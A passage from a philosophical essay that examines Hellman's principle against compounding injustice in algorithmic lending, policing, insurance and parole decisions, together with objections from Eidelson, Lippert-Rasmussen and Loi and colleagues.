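Hellman concedes that big data might reduce the compounding of injustice. Lenders used to rely on a few traits, such as income and credit score, that injustice may have heavily influenced. A larger search could find others that predict repayment as well or better. She cites a 2018 study of bail by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that machine predictions could improve on judges' decisions while reducing racial disparities.

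She nevertheless fears that the problem will grow, because institutions will base more decisions on data that contain the effects of past discrimination. In an October 2020 talk, she said that "what is new is the scope of these problems", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account, *Past injustice and future harm*. In the draft she admits that her prediction is a speculative empirical claim. Her case for treating the matter as urgent depends on that claim, but the principle does not, since a single loan officer with a paper form can also compound an injustice.

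### Predictive policing and video evidence

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) object that Hellman's principle condemns too much to explain why some algorithms seem less fair than others. They compare two systems for deciding where to send police. One uses historical crime data to forecast where crime will occur. The other uses cameras spread evenly across a city. When someone reports a violent crime, the system searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area.

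The forecasting system and the cameras both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, so innocent residents there face more unnecessary stops and a greater risk of police violence. Loi and colleagues assume that violent crime is more common in these neighbourhoods because of segregation, lack of investment and other injustices. Yet the forecasting system seems less fair than the cameras. They argue that Hellman cannot explain this difference, because the same injustice lies behind both the forecasts and the actual crimes. If the police compound that injustice by acting on the forecasts, they also compound it by responding to the crimes.

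Their own explanation is a counterfactual test. One first identifies why a piece of evidence predicts some outcome. If that mechanism is part of a structural injustice, one considers whether the evidence would still predict the outcome in a similar world without the injustice. If not, the evidence fails the test, and institutions should be more cautious about using it to punish people or restrict their freedom.

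Historical crime data usually fail this test. Past crime predicts future crime in a poor neighbourhood because of a long causal chain that includes segregation and *redlining*, the practice of denying mortgages and investment to minority areas. Without these, the authors think, crime would be spread more evenly and its past locations would do little to predict future crime. Data on pickpocketing at a busy station pass the test because crowds would attract thieves in a just society too. Video evidence also passes because a camera would still record whoever was in front of it.

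The conclusion is different when a prediction is used to help someone. If poor housing predicts that a patient will miss appointments, the evidence fails the test, and the authors count this as a reason against denying treatment and in favour of providing transport or housing assistance. Likewise, a city could use historical crime data to install better street lighting. Hellman's principle gives a similar result for a different reason, which is that using the effects of injustice to help a victim does not add to the harm.

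Hellman's distinction between two kinds of injustice in data partly answers the objection. Real forecasting systems often rely on police records, which are inaccurate in the way she describes where officers have watched some neighbourhoods too closely. Evenly spread cameras avoid this problem. She can therefore distinguish many real forecasting systems from the cameras, and the objection applies fully only to forecasts based on correct crime data. Loi and colleagues anticipate part of this answer, arguing that the forecasts would still seem less fair than the cameras if the police demanded stronger evidence from the forecasts, so that both systems made equally many mistakes.

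Another possible reply is that Hellman's reason not to compound injustice is only *pro tanto*, so other reasons can outweigh it. The police might compound an injustice in both cases but have a much stronger justification for responding to a violent crime in progress than for patrolling an area where one may happen. Hellman makes the general point but does not apply it to this comparison, and her article appeared two years before the objection. Loi and colleagues do not consider this reply.

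The reply explains why sending officers might be right in one case and wrong in the other. It does less to explain what Loi and colleagues set out to explain, which is why the camera system seems fairer. A reason still counts when it is outweighed, so on this view the camera system is equally objectionable as a case of compounding, but there are stronger reasons in its favor. One could test the two explanations by imagining a forecast as reliable as the footage, about an equally serious and imminent crime. If the forecast still seemed less fair, the weight of the competing reasons could not be the whole explanation.

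Even if the counterfactual test handles policing better, it cannot replace Hellman's principle, because it permits some of the decisions that most concern her. In the loan example, people below the cut-off repay less often in every group, whatever the cause of their low income. Income would therefore predict repayment even without wage discrimination, and Eidelson argues that the same is true of many predictors. The test thus permits all 200 refusals that resulted from discrimination. Loi and colleagues accept a similar result in medicine. They hold that if diabetes makes a scarce drug less effective, a hospital may take that into account even when injustice contributed to the diabetes, although they agree that denying the drug compounds the injustice.

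## Whether compounding injustice is a wrong of its own

Someone may agree that a hospital compounds an injustice by denying a patient the scarce drug, but doubt that this is what makes the decision troubling. Eidelson and Lippert-Rasmussen have doubts of this kind. They accept that something is often wrong in the cases Hellman describes, but they think that other moral concerns explain it and that the ACI adds nothing.

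Hellman's argument for the principle has three premises:

1. The action worsens the harm of an earlier injustice.
2. An actor who takes the injustice or its effects as a reason for the action is partly responsible for the worsening.
3. This gives the actor a reason against the action, beyond the reason that the harm itself provides.

The third premise is the most controversial. Almost everyone thinks that harming a person needs some justification, whatever that person's history. Hellman goes further, writing that compounding an injustice "is not simply a harm that the action causes". The insurer did not abuse Amy, but it must decide how to respond to the abuse, and Hellman thinks a decision to "pay it forward" has moral significance of its own. Her critics share much of her intuition about Amy but explain it differently.

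### Burdens on people who are already worse off

Charging Amy more looks objectionable because she is already worse off than most people through no fault of her own, and the insurer would make her worse off still. This reason doesn't depend on how she came to be at risk. Eidelson calls the concern to avoid worsening the position of someone already badly off *prioritarian regard*, and he finds it in each of Hellman's cases.

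Prioritarian regard often leads to the same verdict as the ACI, but it depends on different facts. It applies equally to a customer whose risk is high because of an inherited disease, since she did not deserve that either. It also applies to the landlord who raises the rent of a whole building, whatever his reasons, if the abused tenant is badly off. The new burden doesn't need any causal link to the old one. If Amy's bank charged her a fee unrelated to the abuse, her existing hardship would count against the fee just as it counts against the higher premium.

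Lippert-Rasmussen proposes a similar replacement for Hellman's principle, a duty not to "cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off". This duty is narrower than prioritarian regard because the existing disadvantage has to be unjust. Unlike Hellman's principle, it does not require the new harm to result from the old injustice. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, he also discusses a *proportionality duty*, which concerns disproportionately disadvantaging a group that is already unjustly disadvantaged. He argues that the ACI illegitimately gets some of its appeal from this duty. People may notice that Amy is already a victim and credit the ACI with a reaction that the proportionality duty explains.

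Changing Amy's circumstances separates these explanations. Suppose she is rich and, despite the abuse, better off overall than most of the insurer's customers. Prioritarian regard then gives the insurer little reason to spare her, because the cost would fall on customers who mostly have less. The ACI still applies, because the insurer would still be using the abuse to impose a further loss on her. If the higher premium still seems objectionable, that is some evidence that the victim's overall position is not all that matters.

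The proportionality duty is harder to apply to a rich Amy. She is not worse off than the other customers, but she is worse off than she would have been without the abuse. If the duty protects only people who have less than others, it does not explain what is wrong with her premium. If it protects anyone set back by injustice, it covers her, but it also covers much of the population, since many successful people have suffered an injustice.

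Eidelson does not think prioritarian regard can justify discrimination law by itself, because it has no particular connection to race or sex. In *Reed*, the case about who could administer an estate, such regard would count against preferring people with a high-school diploma as much as against preferring men. An employer might also do more for the worst off by keeping an efficient hiring test and giving them the money it saved. The people at the very bottom seldom have the borderline qualifications needed to benefit from a change in the test.

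### Brett and compounding misfortune

Hellman considers whether the earlier harm has to be an injustice. In her example, Brett grew up in a family where crime was common, and his father and older brother are in prison. He commits a crime at 18 and goes to prison too. When he comes up for parole, the data suggest that people with criminal relatives are more likely to reoffend. Hellman allows that if the state should resist counting his family against him, there may also be a reason not to compound misfortune.

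Brett's case is an imperfect test because injustice may have helped draw his father into crime, and his parents may have wronged him by neglecting him. Some readers will also object to the parole rule for a different reason, which is that they think nobody should suffer for what their relatives did. The customer with an inherited disease is a better comparison with Amy. Someone who is equally uneasy about both premiums has reason to think that the abuser's wrongdoing isn't what makes them uneasy.

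Hellman could accept a reason against compounding misfortune and still reject prioritarian regard as a substitute. The state would then have a reason not to hold Brett's family against him, but the engagement condition would still keep that reason from extending to burdens unconnected with his family.

But the extension to misfortune makes it harder to say why engagement matters. In the 2018 chapter, as Eidelson quotes it, an actor who uses an injustice against its victim becomes implicated in the wrongdoing and makes it partly his own. That cannot explain why there is a reason not to compound misfortune, which involves no wrongdoing for the actor to share. In the draft, Hellman says instead that the actor bears some responsibility for the worsening of the harm. This could apply to misfortune as well, but people are ordinarily responsible for harm they knowingly cause, whatever their reasons.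 A landlord who knows that a higher rent will ruin his abused tenant is responsible for that harm too. Hellman needs to show that the insurer's use of the abuse adds to its responsibility.

### Exploiting an injustice

Eidelson agrees that the insurer's reasons might make a moral difference, but he thinks the difference lies in what its action expresses. He starts with the legal scholar Patrick Shin's argument that an employer exploits injustice when it uses race or sex as a statistical proxy. The proxy is useful only because unjust conditions produced the correlation, and the employer profits from it. Eidelson sets aside the harm to badly-off people and the effect on social inequality, and argues that profiting in this way could still be wrong because the actor seems comfortable with the injustice. An insurer that turns Amy's abuse into another number in a pricing formula appears to treat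 the abuse as tolerable.

The appearance of acceptance can be false, as Eidelson admits. An insurer can condemn domestic violence and also recognise that it predicts early death. But its customers may reasonably take the higher price as a sign that it accepts the abuse, especially if they already have grounds to suspect that powerful institutions do not take abuse seriously. An insurer that could foresee this and charged the higher price anyway may reveal more about its attitude.

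To support this reading, Eidelson describes a wealthy Black woman who has recently immigrated from Africa and has suffered little racial injustice. Someone denies her an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates that holds only because of injustice to other people. The decision therefore does not compound an injustice against her. Yet Eidelson feels the same unease about her case as about Amy's, and concludes that it comes from the apparent acceptance of an unjust pattern.

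The example shows that using an injustice can be objectionable without compounding it, but not that the two cases trouble people for the same reason. Hellman already holds that racial classifications are wrong when they demean, and the decision may demean the immigrant. Amy's premium could be wrong for a different reason, or for both.

### Decisions that take no notice of the injustice

According to the expressive explanation, the problem lies in making use of an injustice, so it disappears when the decision-maker would find the same criterion just as useful in a world without the injustice. Hellman cannot accept this consequence, which Eidelson illustrates with two cases adapted from hers.

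In one example, a state uses a personality test that measures propensity for violent crime to decide which prisoners to release early. One prisoner was abused as a child, which affected a trait that the test measures, and he stays in prison because of a score he would not otherwise have had. The trait would predict violence even if nobody had ever abused a child. Eidelson sees no special objection here, even for someone who would object to using the abuse itself as a predictor. He thinks the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is as badly off, as dangerous and as responsible for his situation.

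In the other case, a company opens a shop wherever demand for its products is unmet. It opens one near a business that cannot meet demand because it was robbed. The company could stay away until its competitor recovers, but Eidelson regards that as charity to which the robbed business has no moral claim, and which is probably misdirected, since other people need the money far more.

Hellman's definition covers both decisions because each actor responds to an effect of the injustice. Eidelson grants this but denies that it matters morally. The state cares about violent personalities and the company about unmet demand, and neither needs to consider the abuse or robbery to justify its decision. He compares them with the entrepreneur who knows a competitor was robbed but opens nearby for unrelated reasons. Hellman thinks this entrepreneur does not compound the injustice. Since the robbery plays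 no larger part in the company's reasoning than in the entrepreneur's, Eidelson sees no reason for Hellman to treat them differently.

Hellman's best answer in the draft is her point about Aliyah, that an employer chooses its own hiring criteria against a background of unjust schooling. This shows that the employer is responsible for its choice, but it does not yet distinguish the employer from the entrepreneur, who also chose a location knowing about the robbery.

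A causal difference between the entrepreneur and the company may help Hellman more. The entrepreneur would have opened the shop even without the robbery, whereas the company came only because the robbery left customers unserved. Likewise, the employer would have hired Aliyah if her school had been properly funded. In these cases the old injustice determines who bears the new burden, even if the decision-maker never thinks about it. So Hellman can point to a real difference, even though Eidelson sees none in the actors' reasoning. She still has to persuade people that it matters morally, and many may feel that it does not in Eidelson's personality test case.

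In her 2021 reply, *Personal Responsibility in an Unjust World*, Hellman maintains that compounding injustice is wrong apart from anything it might express. Eidelson quotes her suggestion that their "intuitions lead in different directions" on this point. He is willing to let readers consult their own intuitions, but adds that they should examine general principles as well as cases. He means the method that the philosopher John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together.

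That method creates a difficulty for both Hellman and Eidelson. Hellman has to defend the general view that two equally dangerous and equally unfortunate prisoners can have different claims on the state because someone wronged only one of them. Eidelson has to defend a sharp difference between a parole board that counts the abuse a man suffered as a child against him and one that counts a personality trait the abuse produced, even if both boards would keep him in prison for the same number of years. If the first board's decision is worse only because of what it seems to express about child abuse, the prisoner may wonder why that should matter so much to him.

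How far the principle applies to algorithmic prediction depends on this dispute. Eidelson points out that criminal history would predict reoffending, and employment history would predict job performance, even if injustice had not affected who has which history. A lender or court that uses such predictors is therefore not exploiting an injustice in his sense. Since algorithms are likely to find many relationships of this kind, he concludes that an objection like Hellman's has little bearing on a large share of them. If she is right that responding to an effect of injustice is enough, her principle matters most in these cases.

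Lippert-Rasmussen also finds that what the duty covers depends on how it is formulated, and that algorithmic procedures rarely conflict with some versions of it. This would be true of a version that decision-makers breach only if they act on the fact that someone was victimised, since a judge who consults a risk score usually sees only a number, not the history behind it. His own restatement of Hellman's idea, which allows for mixed motives, covers far more.

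### Compounding without disrespect

The most important of the three objections in Lippert-Rasmussen's article on algorithms is that people can compound an injustice without showing disrespect. If they do show disrespect, the disrespect is enough to explain why the act is wrong. If they do not, he argues, the proportionality duty fully explains any wrong that remains. The fact that the act compounds an injustice therefore adds nothing to the explanation in either case.

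Lippert-Rasmussen applies the argument to tools such as COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, COMPAS bases its predictions on answers to questions and does not use race. Critics say that it compounds injustice when it penalises Black defendants for circumstances that injustice helped to create. He thinks critics should instead object that courts treat these defendants disrespectfully, or that they place a disproportionate further burden on a group that is already unjustly disadvantaged.

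One case can test both halves of this argument and much of Eidelson's. Suppose again that Amy is rich, and that her insurer campaigns against domestic violence, pays for refuges and tells her that the abuse was a grave wrong. It then charges her three times the normal price because of the abuse. She is not badly off compared with other people, and nobody could reasonably think the insurer indifferent. If the price still seems wrong, disrespect and existing disadvantage do not easily explain why, which supports Hellman. If it now seems merely unfortunate, her critics have good reason to think that those concerns produced the original intuition.

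Some people will probably think that the rich customer in this case can pay for her own risk like anyone else, while others will think she should not have to pay for what her abuser did. The second reaction supports Hellman, but it may also express a belief that the abuser should pay, which is a claim about compensation rather than the insurer's reasons.

Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that the duty not to add harm may explain Hellman's cases "in conjunction with a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice". This second duty resembles her idea of engagement, on which the insurer becomes involved in the abuse by using it. If he needs both duties to account for Amy's case, his view is closer to hers. They would still disagree about whether the two considerations are independent. On his view, someone could have a reason not to become implicated in an injustice even if doing so caused no further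 harm to any victim, whereas the ACI applies only when the action also makes the harm worse.

### Patterned inequality

Eidelson's own explanation of what is wrong with accurate but unequal predictions is based on their future effects. He calls inequality *patterned* when it tracks a socially salient trait such as race or sex, and argues that patterned inequality does damage that equally large but random inequality would not.

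Stereotypes can be self-confirming. If employers use race as a sign of skill, Black workers have less reason to acquire skills that employers will not credit, and the resulting gap makes race a better predictor of skill. Segregation adds to the damage, because when people's friends and neighbours are also poor, fewer of them can pass on a job lead or lend money. Stigma then affects how everyone else responds. Eidelson contrasts the punitive American reaction to crack cocaine in Black communities with the more sympathetic reaction to opioids in white ones.

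Selecting people on merit reproduces the pattern, since disadvantage leaves people with fewer of the qualifications that employers and lenders look for. This would be true even if a decision-maker knew exactly who would perform best. Real predictions make it worse, according to Eidelson, because people from disadvantaged groups who would excel tend to have less in common with other high performers. An algorithm that picks the people with the highest predicted chance of success will overlook many of them. He thinks affirmative action and bans on direct and indirect discrimination are justified partly as ways of breaking up the pattern.

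Eidelson says the case for reducing racial inequality would be just as strong if the same inequality had arisen innocently. His argument depends instead on whether an intervention would reduce that inequality. He imagines a bank whose cautious lending rules exclude most Black applicants. Looser rules might increase patterned inequality if they led many of the new borrowers into foreclosure or bankruptcy, and his argument would then favour the cautious rules. Under the ACI, a refused applicant would still have a complaint if discrimination had lowered their income and they would have repaid the loan.

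The two views therefore give different verdicts in several kinds of case:

| Decision | ACI | Patterned inequality |
|---|---|---|
| A height rule excludes most women from a job | No reason against it | A reason against it |
| An employer rejects a white applicant because of poor skills that unjust schooling caused | A reason against it | No reason based on race |
| A firm rejects the wealthy immigrant because of a generalisation about Black candidates | No reason in her own case | A reason against it |
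| A hiring test preserves a racial gap that arose without wrongdoing | No reason against it | A reason against it |
| A bank refuses loans that would increase racial inequality overall | A reason against refusing victims of injustice who would repay | A reason for refusing |

These differences reflect a disagreement about whose complaint matters. Eidelson thinks discrimination law gives a rejected applicant rights because helping her would improve the wider pattern, which does not imply that the employer wronged her. He believes some discrimination also wrongs individuals, for instance by showing them disrespect, but he keeps that separate from this rationale for the law. Hellman's principle gives Aliyah a complaint of her own, based on what happened to her and what the employer then did. A rejected applicant might describe her grievance this way, but the principle offers nothing to people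 who suffer from the pattern without having been wronged themselves.

Hellman agrees that patterned inequality is harmful and that people have reason not to entrench it. She denies that it fully explains the unease about algorithmic prediction, and Amy's case gives this view some support. Strangers can't recognise abuse victims as a group, so charging them a higher premium does little to sustain a visible social hierarchy, except to the extent that most of them are women. Eidelson has to rely on prioritarian regard and expression to explain what is wrong with the higher premium.

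Hellman can cover the cases of Amy, Aliyah and Darnell with one principle, while Eidelson needs several. This is only a small advantage, because she also accepts that patterned inequality is harmful and that demeaning people is wrong, so her full list of reasons is no shorter than his. The two main concerns are also compatible, since an employer could have reason both to avoid worsening the racial pattern and not to hold Aliyah's schooling against her.
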